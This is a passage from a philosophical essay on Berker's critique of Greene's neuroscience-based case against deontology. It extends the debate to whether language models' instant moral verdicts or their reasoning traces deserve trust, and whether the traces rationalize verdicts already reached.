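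Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful evolutionary arguments, which start from the premise that moral judgments could have helped our ancestors reproduce without being true. Joyce concludes that all our moral judgments are unjustified. Street concludes that all our value judgments would be unjustified if certain realist views of value were correct. Neither conclusion favours consequentialism. Someone could try to show that consequentialist intuitions, unlike deontological ones, had to be true to be useful. Berker can't see how such an argument would work, and brain scans would play no part in it.

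### The argument from morally irrelevant factors

Berker thinks Greene and Singer have a better argument, which concerns what the intuitions respond to.

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a dilemma is personal or impersonal.
2. Whether a dilemma is personal or impersonal is morally irrelevant.
3. So the emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to something morally irrelevant.
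4. So deontological intuitions have no normative force, while consequentialist ones do.

Singer defends the claim of irrelevance by asking why it should matter whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago or in one that became possible only two hundred years ago. The claim is a moral judgment, as he and Greene both acknowledge, and no experiment could establish it. The argument therefore doesn't try to derive an "ought" from an "is". Berker counts this in its favour but raises four worries, starting with the least serious.

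Berker doubts that deontological intuitions respond to whether a dilemma is personal. Greene modelled his "me hurt you" criteria on Thomson's 1985 proposal for solving the trolley problem, and Kamm had devised her turntable case as a counterexample to that proposal. Finding out exactly what the intuitions respond to may be as hard as solving the trolley problem.

A correct description of what deontological intuitions respond to might also make it less plausible that those factors are morally irrelevant. A killer's distance from the victim seems not to matter, but it is much less obvious that it doesn't matter whether someone creates a new threat or redirects an existing one, a distinction that Greene's technical criteria included. Berker accuses Greene of a "shell game" because he uses the technical criteria to sort the dilemmas, then returns to the everyday idea of "up close and personal"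 harm to argue that the difference is irrelevant.

Berker also says that a fault in deontological intuitions doesn't make consequentialist ones better. A deontologist can reply that those who make consequentialist judgments overlook things that matter, such as the separateness of persons, or treat people as containers for well-being. The two sides then have the same dispute as before about what matters.

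His most serious worry is that the neuroscience makes no difference to the argument. The premises would support the conclusion just as well without the word "emotional", the evolutionary story, or the idea of two separate processes. The argument would work equally well if a single faculty produced both kinds of intuition by responding to two kinds of feature. It needs only a claim about which features people's verdicts respond to and a claim about which features matter.

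Greene and Singer must therefore either appeal to what is morally relevant, which makes the neuroscience unnecessary, or keep the neuroscience and fall back on one of the bad arguments. Berker asks, half seriously, whether we should also scan people while they judge that a factor is irrelevant, then scan others while they assess that judgment, and so on without end.

### What work can the science do?

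In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he circulated as work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that moral conclusions can't follow from scientific findings alone. But an argument that needs a moral premise may also need a scientific finding. The finding that race influences capital juries supports a moral conclusion only with the premise that race ought not to matter, yet he thinks it would be "crazy" to say that the finding contributes nothing. Someone who opposes racism might be certain that the upstanding citizens of his state could never let race influence their decisions, and the evidence could change his mind.

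He gives an argument of the same form about trolley cases, using an experiment that his group published in 2009. Separate groups of people judged four versions of the footbridge case. The share who found the action acceptable was:

| How the man falls | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| The agent opens a trapdoor with a switch on the footbridge | 59% |
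| The agent opens it with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference, but approval nearly doubled when the agent used a switch instead of pushing. Greene calls the relevant factor "personal force", meaning roughly that the agent's own muscles deliver the push. Almost nobody thinks this matters morally, so he concludes that people's judgments about trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable.

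Berker objected in a footnote that participants in this study who wouldn't assume the five were certain to be saved also tended to disapprove of the action, so not everyone was judging the same case. Greene replies that his group measured these expectations and controlled for them, which reduced the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about a tenth. Berker also asked how people would judge forcing the man off at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping backwards. Those cases might reveal further influences, but they couldn't overturn the finding that pushing affects people's judgments.

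The experiment is a good answer to the charge that science contributes nothing. It also weakens Berker's claim that Greene would in effect have to solve the trolley problem before he could discount anyone's intuitions. He may have to solve it to discount all deontological intuitions at once, but not to draw a conclusion from a single comparison. If people's verdicts change when a pole replaces a switch, and that difference shouldn't matter, then at least some of those verdicts are wrong, whatever else people are responding to.

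But the experiment was a survey, and its result would be the same if the dual-process theory were false. Greene gives the theory a role by arguing that it shows which kind of response is at fault. Consequentialists who judge trolley cases knowingly count deaths. All four versions have the same number of deaths, so counting can't explain why the answers differ. People who give deontological answers often can't say what principle they are following. Greene concludes that their automatic responses must be to blame.

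This argument shows that counting lives avoids one particular mistake, but other rules avoid it too. Someone who follows the deontological rule of never killing one person to save five will give the same answer in all four versions. Greene admits that the argument does not rule out a revised form of deontology. His broader case against deontological intuitions relies on the camera comparison and on unfamiliar problems.

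### Two rejoinders

In *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, Königs (2018) says that a reply to Berker must use the psychological findings in its argument and that the argument must be sound. He thinks Greene's claim that automatic responses cause the unreliable judgments uses the findings but isn't sound. The unreliable judgments are intuitive, but it doesn't follow that they are unreliable because they are intuitive. Even if it did, reasoned judgments could also have faults.

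Königs illustrates this with a version of the switch case in which the one person on the side track is your own child. Someone who only counts lives will hit the switch. Many people would say that she is ignoring something relevant, even though she isn't responding to anything irrelevant. That criticism still applies even though she reached her answer by reasoning.

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell point out that deontologists agree with Greene that personal force is irrelevant, whereas consequentialists deny that kinship matters in itself. Only the argument about personal force therefore starts from a premise that the other side accepts. Königs agrees, and thinks Berker was unfair to say that the argument doesn't advance the debate. He also thinks the objection about the child is too plausible to ignore.

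Greene has increasingly relied on experiments that show which factors influence people's moral judgments. By 2014 he had named two such factors in trolley cases: personal force, and whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect. Königs replies that this is different research from the kind Berker criticized. Greene himself had called the dual-process theory and the personal/impersonal distinction "completely orthogonal", because either could be right if the other were wrong. So if the experiments matter morally and the dual-process theory doesn't, Berker's main claim stands.

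Many deontologists think it does matter whether a harm is a means or a side effect, which causes Greene another problem. They defend the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is harder to justify a harm you intend than one you merely foresee. Greene thinks philosophers adopted the doctrine because it sums up their intuitions, and that nothing else supports it. Lott replies that Greene overlooks the reasons its defenders give. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that when you harm someone as a means, you treat them as material for your own plans, which violates an ideal of people as equals who should each serve only purposes they can share.

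As with Joe and Jane, Lott holds that everything depends on whether such a reason is a good one, whatever the brain scans show. He allows that science can reveal that a factor such as personal force sways our judgments even though we consider it irrelevant. He presents this as a point about self-awareness, but Greene's argument about personal force requires little more.

Berker also allows neuroscience an indirect role. Suppose people use the same brain area to judge certain moral cases and to tell intentional acts from accidents outside morality. Researchers might then check whether intention distinguishes those moral cases from others. Berker compares this to a mathematician suggesting that a friend try a particular theorem in a proof. The proof's validity doesn't depend on who made the suggestion.

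### The same arguments about instant verdicts

Berker wrote about people and brain scans, but each argument he examined has a counterpart for language models, with instant verdicts in place of emotional intuitions. The crudest counterpart is that a model's reasoned verdict deserves more trust than its instant one because the model reasoned first. Like the argument about emotion, this one needs a reason to think that how a verdict is reached affects its reliability.

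De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns of a similar mistake about human judgment. Psychologists often call slow, deliberate thinking System 2, and research on logical reasoning associates it with correct answers. Readers may infer that utilitarian judgments must be correct if System 2 produces them. They may make the same inference about reasoning models, because these models became known for their performance in mathematics and programming.

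Nobody has tested the model's fast dispositions on unfamiliar problems, so the argument from training history does give a reason to distrust its fast verdicts on them. But the reason is the lack of testing rather than the speed, since an equally fast verdict on a familiar problem, such as lying to a friend, is much more trustworthy.

Calling instant verdicts heuristics, or rough approximations of the answer that careful reasoning would give, assumes that we already know the right answer. If a model's instant answer to whether to push the stranger is "no" and its answer after two pages of reasoning is "yes", we can call the "no" a failed shortcut only if we already believe that "yes" is right. Treating the reasoned answer as the standard would settle the question by definition. The two pages will also contain shortcuts. For example, they might cover the effects on the families of the stranger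 and the five workmen but leave out what would happen to people's trust in one another if pushing became acceptable.

A critic could extend the evolutionary argument to training and conclude that a model's instant verdicts carry no weight, because neither text prediction nor ratings of the model's answers reward true moral beliefs as such. But if this argument discredits the instant verdicts, it also discredits the reasoned ones, just as Joyce's argument counts against moral judgments of every kind. The same training shaped the reasoning trace, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems didn't reward true moral beliefs either.

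Because the two verdicts share an origin, that origin can't be our reason for preferring one, but one may still be more reliable than the other. The same schooling teaches a child to add in her head and on paper, and she will probably make fewer mistakes on paper.

A critic could try to show that some part of training distorts instant verdicts in particular. Perhaps the raters saw mostly short answers to moral questions and preferred cautious ones, so the model learned to say "no" quickly whenever a question mentions a death. That would be a reason to distrust the quick "no", but the critic would have to show that the mere mention of a death changes the instant verdict, that it shouldn't, and that reasoning reduces the effect. The argument would then rest on morally irrelevant factors rather than on the verdict's origins.

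That argument applies well to AI models, however long they take to answer. Consider again the hospital program that predicts an unconscious patient's wishes. Suppose a model sides with the wife or the program, whichever the user describes first. If the order is morally irrelevant, the model's verdict on this case isn't trustworthy. Writing 2,000 words before each answer doesn't help if the verdict still changes with the order. Instant verdicts that stayed the same in either order would not be open to this objection.

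Berker's other worries also apply. The order might seem relevant if it were described differently. People often mention first what they think is most important, so a model that gives extra weight to the opening sentence may be picking up something about what the user values. And a fault in the instant verdict doesn't show that the reasoned one is sound. A reasoning trace might remove the effect of the order but consider only the patient's chances of survival, and ignore a promise that his wife made to him. To prefer the reasoned verdict on these grounds, we would have to examine what each verdict takes into account and what it leaves out.

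### When the process is still evidence

Greene's best reply is that we often don't know which factors a verdict depends on. He holds that the link between the process that produces a judgment and the judgment's sensitivity to irrelevant factors is "contingent, probabilistic, and empirical". If so, the process can be useful evidence even though it proves nothing about a particular case.

Probability theory makes the point precise. Let M be the way a verdict came about, either instantly or after reasoning, and let F be the pattern of features it responds to. If M tells us nothing more about whether the verdict is right once we know F, then

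P(right | M) = Σ P(F | M) × P(right | F),

where the sum covers all the patterns the verdict might follow.

As an invented example, suppose every verdict follows one of two patterns. Verdicts that follow the good pattern are right 80% of the time, and verdicts that follow the bad one are right 50% of the time. Instant verdicts follow the good pattern in 40% of cases, and reasoned verdicts in 70%. An instant verdict is then right with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, and a reasoned one with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Someone who knows only whether a verdict was instant or reasoned should prefer the reasoned one. But if she learns that the reasoned verdict follows the bad pattern, the chance that it is right falls to 0.5, and an instant verdict that follows the good pattern, at 0.8, would be the better guide.

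So Greene can be right about verdicts we haven't examined, and Berker about those we have. But the real figures are hard to find. To learn that 70% of reasoned verdicts follow the good pattern, someone has to sample verdicts, work out what each responds to, and judge whether those features matter. This still requires the moral judgment that Berker insists on, only at an earlier stage. The figures also have to hold for the new case, which is hardest to establish when that case is unlike any in the sample.

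Berker might reject even this much. He imagines that a brain area active whenever people make an obvious mathematical mistake is also active whenever they have a certain moral intuition. He is inclined to keep trusting the intuition unless it turns out to involve the same confusion, and he asks whether anyone would start killing babies because the intuition against infanticide activated that area. Nobody would, but we have plenty of other grounds for condemning infanticide. If an intuition were our only view about a case, it would be reasonable for such a finding to make us somewhat less confident in it.

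How much we can learn from the process depends on the quality of the feedback that shaped it, and Königs doubts that people get good feedback on their moral judgments. Touching a hot stove hurts at once, but a person can be wrong about abortion or capital punishment all her life and never notice. Culture isn't a dependable source of feedback either, because a norm can survive by benefiting people who are able to indoctrinate others, or because it is easy to learn or emotionally appealing.

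Raters give a language model something like an error signal, which is more feedback than most people get on their views about capital punishment. But good ratings show only that the model's verdicts match the raters' views, so Greene's requirement of a good trainer still applies.

Evidence about how judgments arise can also count against the judgments Greene defends. Berker notes that many patients whose brain damage makes them more likely to approve of the push also make decisions in their own lives that are disastrous by almost any standard. Greene can answer that emotional responses are useful in personal life because its situations are familiar. But anyone who cites these patients as evidence that approval comes from reasoning still has to explain why we should trust their approval when so many of their other decisions are bad.

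Language models make it easier to test which features of a case affect a verdict, without relying on how the verdict was produced. People remember the previous question and try to be consistent, which is one reason to give different versions of a case to separate groups, as Greene's team did with its four footbridge cases. Lott mentions research in which philosophers and non-philosophers tended to judge a pair of such cases differently depending on which came first. A model that starts a new conversation without any stored memory has no earlier answers to match, so an experimenter can give it the same case thousands of times, change a single word, and see how often the answer changes.

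Ten features with two settings each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a case. Twenty answers to each version would make 20,480 answers, too many to reasonably ask of one person but practical for a model. Running the whole set with reasoning on and off would show whether the instant and reasoned verdicts respond to the same features.

Such tests only cover features that someone thought to vary, and changing one word can change more than one feature. If "a stranger" becomes "a man" in the footbridge case, the wording may no longer imply that the agent doesn't know him. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every version.

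A reasoning trace can help in the indirect way that Berker allows for neuroscience, by giving experimenters ideas about which features to test. If the wife's tears come up in the trace for the hospital case, the experimenter can rewrite the case so that she is calm. Her tears need not have influenced the first answer, because the rewritten case will test whether they did. If the verdict changes, someone still has to decide whether her tears should have made a difference.

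## The case that written reasoning justifies a verdict already reached

Psychologists have often found that the reasons people give for their verdicts did not influence those verdicts. People may reach a verdict first, find reasons for it afterwards, and sincerely believe that the reasons came first. If language models work in a similar way, a model may reach a verdict instantly and then produce reasoning to justify it. Its trace in the hospital case could then discuss the wife's tears at length even if they had no effect on the verdict.

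### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, describes how people react to a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together. They sleep together once, using two forms of birth control. They enjoy it and keep it secret, and it brings them closer. Most people immediately say that this was wrong, then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the birth control. They say the pair will suffer emotionally, although the story rules that out. Many end by saying that they can't explain it but just know it's wrong. Haidt calls people in this position "morally dumbfounded".

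Haidt's explanation is the social intuitionist model. He defines a moral intuition as a verdict that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of any steps that led to it. Intuitions normally cause moral judgments, and reasoning follows if someone asks for a justification. People then reason like a lawyer building a case, although they may believe they are looking for the truth.

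Reasoning can still affect moral judgment in Haidt's model. One person's reasons can trigger new intuitions in someone else, and people can trigger new intuitions in themselves by imagining themselves in another's position. People can also reason their way to a verdict that goes against their first reaction, but Haidt thinks this is rare and happens mainly when that reaction is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. He offers the model as a plausible description of how people judge, not as a recommendation.

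It is hard to tell from what people say whether a reason or a verdict came first. Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who believed life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. The researchers took the belief to be the cause of the opposition. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well have caused the belief. He and two colleagues had asked Americans and Brazilians about acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most people said nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. How much an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did.

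That result is also a correlation, and someone who condemned the act for a different reason would be bothered by it too. The stories are unusual, because the researchers wrote them to exclude the most obvious grounds for condemning anything. People who can't defend their verdict on Julie and Mark might still have had a reason for it, for example that the two took a foolish risk that happened to turn out well. Looking for reasons also sometimes alters verdicts. Ng and colleagues found that people who thought about reasons became more sensitive to moral norms.

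### Mistakes about causes

Haidt drew on older research about everyday choices, where the cause is easier to identify because the experimenter controls it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had any effect.

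In another of their studies, people watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who was friendly in one version and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked him more and rated his looks, mannerisms and accent as more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, but the experiment shows that their verdict on him had made them find those traits more irritating.

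Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people guess at the causes of their judgments rather than observing them, using general beliefs about what would plausibly cause such a judgment. Their evidence is that people who only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses as people who had taken part. An explanation will therefore be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.

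They also admit that some of their participants may have been partly right. In one study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the pairs raised the average share who gave the expected word (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained their answer by saying, for instance, that their mother used Tide. On those averages, about half of the people who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, so their explanations could be true.

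*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that researchers who cite the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position affected her choice. This objection may defend introspection, but it helps little if someone relies on her advice, because he needs to know whether position affected her choice and she can't tell him.

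### Greene's charge against deontology

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene uses these findings to argue that deontological philosophy is largely confabulation, which means making up an explanation without realizing it. One of his examples is a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate. The right hemisphere saw a snow scene, and the left hand, which it controlled, picked out a picture of a shovel. The left hemisphere, which handles speech, had seen only a chicken claw. When asked about the shovel, the patient said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, who reported the case, thought that everyone confabulates to some extent.

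Greene thinks that if automatic emotional responses cause most deontological verdicts, and people habitually invent reasons for what they do automatically, we should expect them to come up with a philosophy of rights and duties. People react to pushing the man with a "no" that allows no negotiation, and they express it by saying that he has a right not to be pushed.

Haidt's model applies to every school of moral philosophy, but Greene largely exempts consequentialism. He argues that weighing everything that matters takes deliberate thought, because an emotional alarm can only make an act feel required or forbidden. He concedes that people could also reach a deontological verdict by reasoning, for instance by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, but he doubts that they usually do.

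Greene's test for rationalization is whether something unrelated to a person's stated reasons predicts their verdicts, so it doesn't require finding a flaw in the argument. Suppose your friend Alice explains her opinions of the people she dates by their wit, charm or self-absorption. After scores of dates, you notice that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. Height predicts her verdicts but has nothing to do with her stated reasons, so those reasons are probably rationalizations. Greene sees the same pattern in philosophers whose complicated theories of rights permit the switch and forbid the push, which is also the case that provokes a strong emotional reaction.

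He also notes that people don't apply their reasons consistently. Someone who refuses to push may say that the end doesn't justify the means. But most people approve of turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case, where the side track rejoins the main one and the trolley would still reach the five if the body of the man on the side track didn't stop it. Turning the trolley there also uses a man as a means to save the five, so the stated reason can't fully explain the refusal to push.

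Philosophers have a reasonable defence against the comparison with Alice. Many of them openly start from verdicts about cases and look for a principle that fits, so they aren't misreporting what caused the verdict. In *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?*, the philosopher Emilian Mihailov distinguishes two ways to understand what Greene means by confabulation, and he also rejects Greene's hypothesis.

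The exemption for consequentialism seems to be the weakest part of Greene's case. In Bago and De Neys's experiment, most people who ended with a consequentialist answer had started with it, so any extended argument they gave came after the verdict. Haidt's general version of the charge is therefore more plausible. It is also easier to apply to language models, because it doesn't depend on which verdict a model gives.

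### The charge against reasoning traces

Language models are well equipped to rationalize because their training text includes so much moral argument on both sides of familiar disputes that they can supply fluent reasons for almost any verdict. In the footbridge case, a model can defend "no" by writing about the stranger's rights or "yes" by writing about the families of the five workmen. Skill in argument doesn't protect people from rationalizing. In one experiment, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel manipulated participants' intuitions about particular cases, and philosophers were more likely than other academics to then endorse whichever moral principles matched those intuitions.

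The people in the stocking study explained their choices afterwards, whereas a model writes its trace before its answer. But the trace may not determine the answer, even though it comes first. The network has processed the whole question by the time it produces the first word of the trace, and it may already strongly favour one answer. It could then write a trace that leads to that answer, much as a school debater writes a speech for the side she was assigned.

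Suppose a model writes, in the hospital case, that nobody has tested the program's forecasts on decisions to end treatment, and that the wife has known her husband for thirty years. It then answers that the doctors should side with the wife. Three different causal structures could have produced this answer.

The trace may have produced the verdict, in which case the model had no settled answer until it wrote that the forecasts were weak. An experimenter could test this by replacing that sentence with a report that the program predicted such decisions correctly 95 times out of 100, then letting the model continue. If the trace did produce the verdict, the model should become more likely to side with the program.

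The network may have favoured the wife as soon as it had processed the question, and then generated the doubts about the program to support that verdict. If so, changing the sentence about the forecasts should make little difference. The model might still favour the wife without using the new figure, or after generating another objection, such as the patient's privacy.

A third factor may instead have produced both the trace and the verdict. For example, an opening sentence from the user about the couple's long marriage may have made the model more likely to write about how well wives know their husbands and, separately, to answer in the wife's favour. Editing the trace would again make little difference to the verdict, but rewriting the user's opening would change it, even if the experimenter supplied the old trace word for word.

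Editing the trace therefore can't show whether the early preference produces the trace or the user's opening affects the trace and the verdict separately. To find out, an experimenter would have to reverse the early preference inside the network without changing the user's text. The trace should then favour the program in the first case and stay much the same in the second.

Reading the traces alone is even less informative. Suppose the model's verdict favours the wife in 80 runs out of 100, and the trace agrees with the verdict every time. All three structures would produce this agreement. Now suppose the experimenter gives the model a trace that favours the program in every run. If the trace determines the verdict, the number of verdicts for the wife should fall to almost zero. If the trace has no effect, the number should stay at about 80. A fall to 50 would suggest that both the trace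 and something else affect the verdict.

Such an experiment has to change the reasons without stating a new conclusion. If the edited trace ends with "so the doctors should follow the program", the model may repeat that conclusion regardless of the reasons. An unchanged verdict also does not prove that the model reached it before reasoning, because the rest of the trace may contain other good reasons for it.

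### Why moral questions are especially exposed

A model that skips the intermediate steps of a long multiplication will probably get it wrong, but it can often answer a moral question without writing out any reasoning first. When it does write out its reasoning on a moral question, it may therefore already have reached a verdict before it starts.

Moral questions also lack a check that would expose a bad argument. A mistake in a mathematics trace usually leads to a wrong answer, which training discourages. A trace about the hospital case can have a serious gap and still end in a verdict that raters like. Training could then reward the verdict and the fluent prose without correcting the gap.

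These reasons for suspicion don't show that traces have no effect on moral verdicts. If Haidt is right that private reasoning matters most when the first reaction is weak, something similar may be true of models. A trace would then affect the verdict more in the hospital case than in the case of lying to a friend, where a model probably gives the same answer nearly every time. This would fit Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems.

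### Good arguments that came second

Even if the verdict came first, the argument for it may be sound. A mathematician might believe a theorem on a hunch and prove it a year later. The proof justifies her belief, for her and for anyone who can follow it, though it didn't cause the belief. This fits Berker's view that the origin of a judgment doesn't settle its worth. If a trace includes the claim that nobody has tested the hospital program on decisions to end treatment, a doctor can check it. If the claim is true, it counts against the program regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

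So a rationalizing trace can be worth reading, in the way that a defence lawyer's speech is worth hearing. But lawyers leave out whatever hurts their case, and a good one can be persuasive for either side. By Bayes' rule, learning that a model has written a persuasive trace multiplies the odds that its verdict is right by

P(persuasive | right) / P(persuasive | wrong).

If a model can write a persuasive trace for 90 per cent of right verdicts and 90 per cent of wrong ones, a persuasive trace is no evidence that the verdict is right. If it can do so for only 30 per cent of wrong verdicts, a persuasive trace triples the odds that the verdict is right. A reader can learn more by checking the argument than by noticing whether it persuades them.

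*MoReBench* (2025) measured how well models argue about moral questions, using 1,000 dilemmas. Some come from everyday life (whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness), and in others an AI system must act on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). The researchers collected reasoning traces from 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas, and another language model checked each trace against the criteria. The grading didn't depend on which conclusion a trace reached.

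On average, the traces satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but 47.9 per cent of those about logic, which mostly concern the weighing of conflicting considerations. (These averages match the paper's results for each model, although its text gives lower averages.) The logic scores ranged from 26.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1 per cent for the larger of two Qwen3 models. In one dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that chess students who depend on an AI tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament.

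Models' overall scores barely correlated with their results on mathematics and programming tests, which is further evidence that reasoning skill doesn't simply carry over to ethics. The comparison between models is rough, because the researchers mostly had only summaries of the traces for closed models such as GPT-5. Still, a trace read as an argument is likely to have gaps.

The researchers also tested whether their criteria favoured one side. For 30 of the dilemmas, they gave one group of experts randomly chosen conclusions to defend and asked another group to defend the opposite conclusions. The best traces from the first group scored 0.53 on average and those from the second scored 0.55. The difference is not significant, which suggests that the criteria are fair. But a high score can't show that the reasons produced the verdict, because these experts knew their conclusions before they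 started writing.

If someone follows an argument to a conclusion that feels wrong, that is a sign that the argument is producing the verdict. Greene credits Kant with doing this when Kant held that one must not lie even to a would-be murderer, and observes that modern Kantians try to explain this conclusion away. When the conclusion is comfortable, we can't tell from even a good argument whether its author would have changed her mind if the argument had failed.

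The doctor in the hospital case might learn that researchers had tested the program on decisions to end treatment, and that it did well. If the trace produced the model's verdict, telling the model this should make it less likely to side with the wife. If the verdict came first, the model may produce another objection to the program, as people did when they remembered that Julie and Mark had used birth control. The doctor can judge the new objection on its merits. But he can't assume that the model's next verdict, with a trace that nobody has time to check, will depend on whether the argument for it is good.

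## Whether an instant verdict is like an automatic intuition

Greene's argument is about automatic intuitions, so it applies to a model's instant verdicts only to the extent that those verdicts resemble such intuitions. Six features of an automatic intuition recur in Greene's work and Haidt's: it is quick, its steps are hidden, it has emotional force, it responds to particular subjects, past feedback has shaped it, and it tends to persist despite arguments against it.

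### Speed and hidden steps

The speed of a language model's instant verdict is less informative than the speed of a person's. When someone refuses within two seconds to push the man in the footbridge case, the short time is a clue to the kind of process behind the refusal. A language model runs every token through the same number of layers, so the first word of its answer to the footbridge case takes about as much computation as the first word of a recipe. A reasoning trace consists of thousands of equally quick steps. The model's verdict is instant because a user or an experimenter asked for no reasoning.

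One network produces both the verdict and the reasoning trace, so a model doesn't need a second system to reason. This is why *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) could compare instant and thinking answers across five leading models. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar picture of people, in which a fast judgment completes a familiar pattern and deliberation is a long chain of such completions. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Completing the familiar pattern gives ten cents as the price of the ball, while a longer chain of steps leads to the right answer, five cents.

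If that is right about people, having a single network doesn't make models very different from us. But it does affect Greene's argument, which contrasts automatic settings with a manual mode that works differently. Because a model uses the same network for instant verdicts and for reasoning, any advantage of reasoning has to come from the extra steps.

The steps behind an instant verdict are hidden from the user, like those behind a human intuition, but researchers can examine them more closely in a model than in a person. At each layer, the network represents each token of text as a long list of numbers (3,584 in one common model). Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some feature of the text from these numbers. They can also steer the model by adding a fixed pattern, called a direction or vector, to the numbers as the model runs. A probe can show that information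 is present, but showing that the information affects the answer requires an intervention such as steering.

### Emotional force

Emotional words can change a model's verdicts whether or not the model has emotions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases like "feeling joy" to first-person accounts of everyday acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a seven-point scale. Pleasant emotions generally raised the ratings and unpleasant ones lowered them. In the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, the average shifts reached 1.21 points up and 1.15 points down. In a second set of cases, about what people deserve, the added emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims up to 20% of the time. Human raters showed no such systematic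 shifts.

The experiment varied the emotions of the person in the story, whereas Greene's theory is about the emotions of the person judging, so the result doesn't show that models are more emotional than people. Remorse is unpleasant, but it also raised the ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the person has a conscience.

The funny television clip in Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment changed the mood of the people judging. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a closer parallel, in which researchers steered the models themselves towards an emotion. Disgust led to harsher condemnation, and anger led the model Qwen3 to assign more severe punishments. An induced state resembling disgust can therefore affect a verdict, but this doesn't show that such a state influences the verdict when an unsteered model refuses to push the man.

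### Subject, feedback and argument

A fear of snakes has a narrow domain, but the network that judges the footbridge case will also answer questions about snakes and tax returns. Instant verdicts as a class therefore don't have a narrow domain, though some of the dispositions behind them might.

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked for these with software that lists a model's most active neurons and attaches an AI-written description to each. Across 54 moral prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked ethics neuron was typically third on the list for trolley cases, but ninth for the other prompts, which included policy questions and role-play. Some neurons associated with a prompt's setting also ranked high. The researchers suggest that a case's wording may select the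 features that dominate, and that the model then answers within that frame. This would be somewhat like an alarm with a narrow trigger. But they only observed the neurons, without intervening on them, and claim no structural analogy with human moral cognition.

Past feedback clearly shapes instant verdicts, though much of it is unlike the feedback a child gets from a hot stove. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They looked for five concerns from Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt helped develop: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They detected all five in every model before this training, which strengthened some and weakened others. Steering the models along the directions for these concerns also changed their answers to a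 moral questionnaire. Much of what an instant verdict draws on therefore seems to come from predicting what people wrote about right and wrong.

Argument can change a model's instant verdict more easily than a human intuition, at least within a conversation. A model will often follow an argument or instruction included in the question. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, told three models to apply either Kantian ethics or utilitarianism, and the reasons the models gave changed accordingly. A person can also argue like a utilitarian on request, but may still feel that it is wrong to push someone off the footbridge. The disposition behind a model's verdict is harder to change than the verdict. A conversation doesn't alter the network, so the old answer will tend to return in the next conversation.

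### Remembered arguments and trained refusals

An instant verdict may repeat a conclusion that people reached long ago by reasoning. A doctor who says at once that antibiotics won't cure a cold is remembering what others found out by slow research. She may not recall the evidence, but we wouldn't call her answer a gut reaction. Similarly, a model's instant "no" to the man who wants to fake an illness may draw on thousands of advice columns whose writers thought about small lies.

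Training text also contains many gut reactions. Saim and Jiang point out that emotional intuitions shape much of the moral discussion on social media and in the news. The advice columnists may have been rationalizing too. A quick answer could come from any of these sources and would look the same.

We could tell them apart by checking whether the verdict has the right exceptions. People who have thought carefully about lying usually discuss the lie that saves a life. If the "no" comes from their reasoning, it should change to "yes" when the fake illness would keep the man away from someone who plans to kill him. A bare aversion to deception would produce "no" in both cases.

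Remembered arguments help less with a new problem, such as the hospital case, or a disputed one, such as the footbridge case. If a model's instant verdicts draw on stored deliberation, more problems count as familiar for it, but Greene's worry still applies to the rest.

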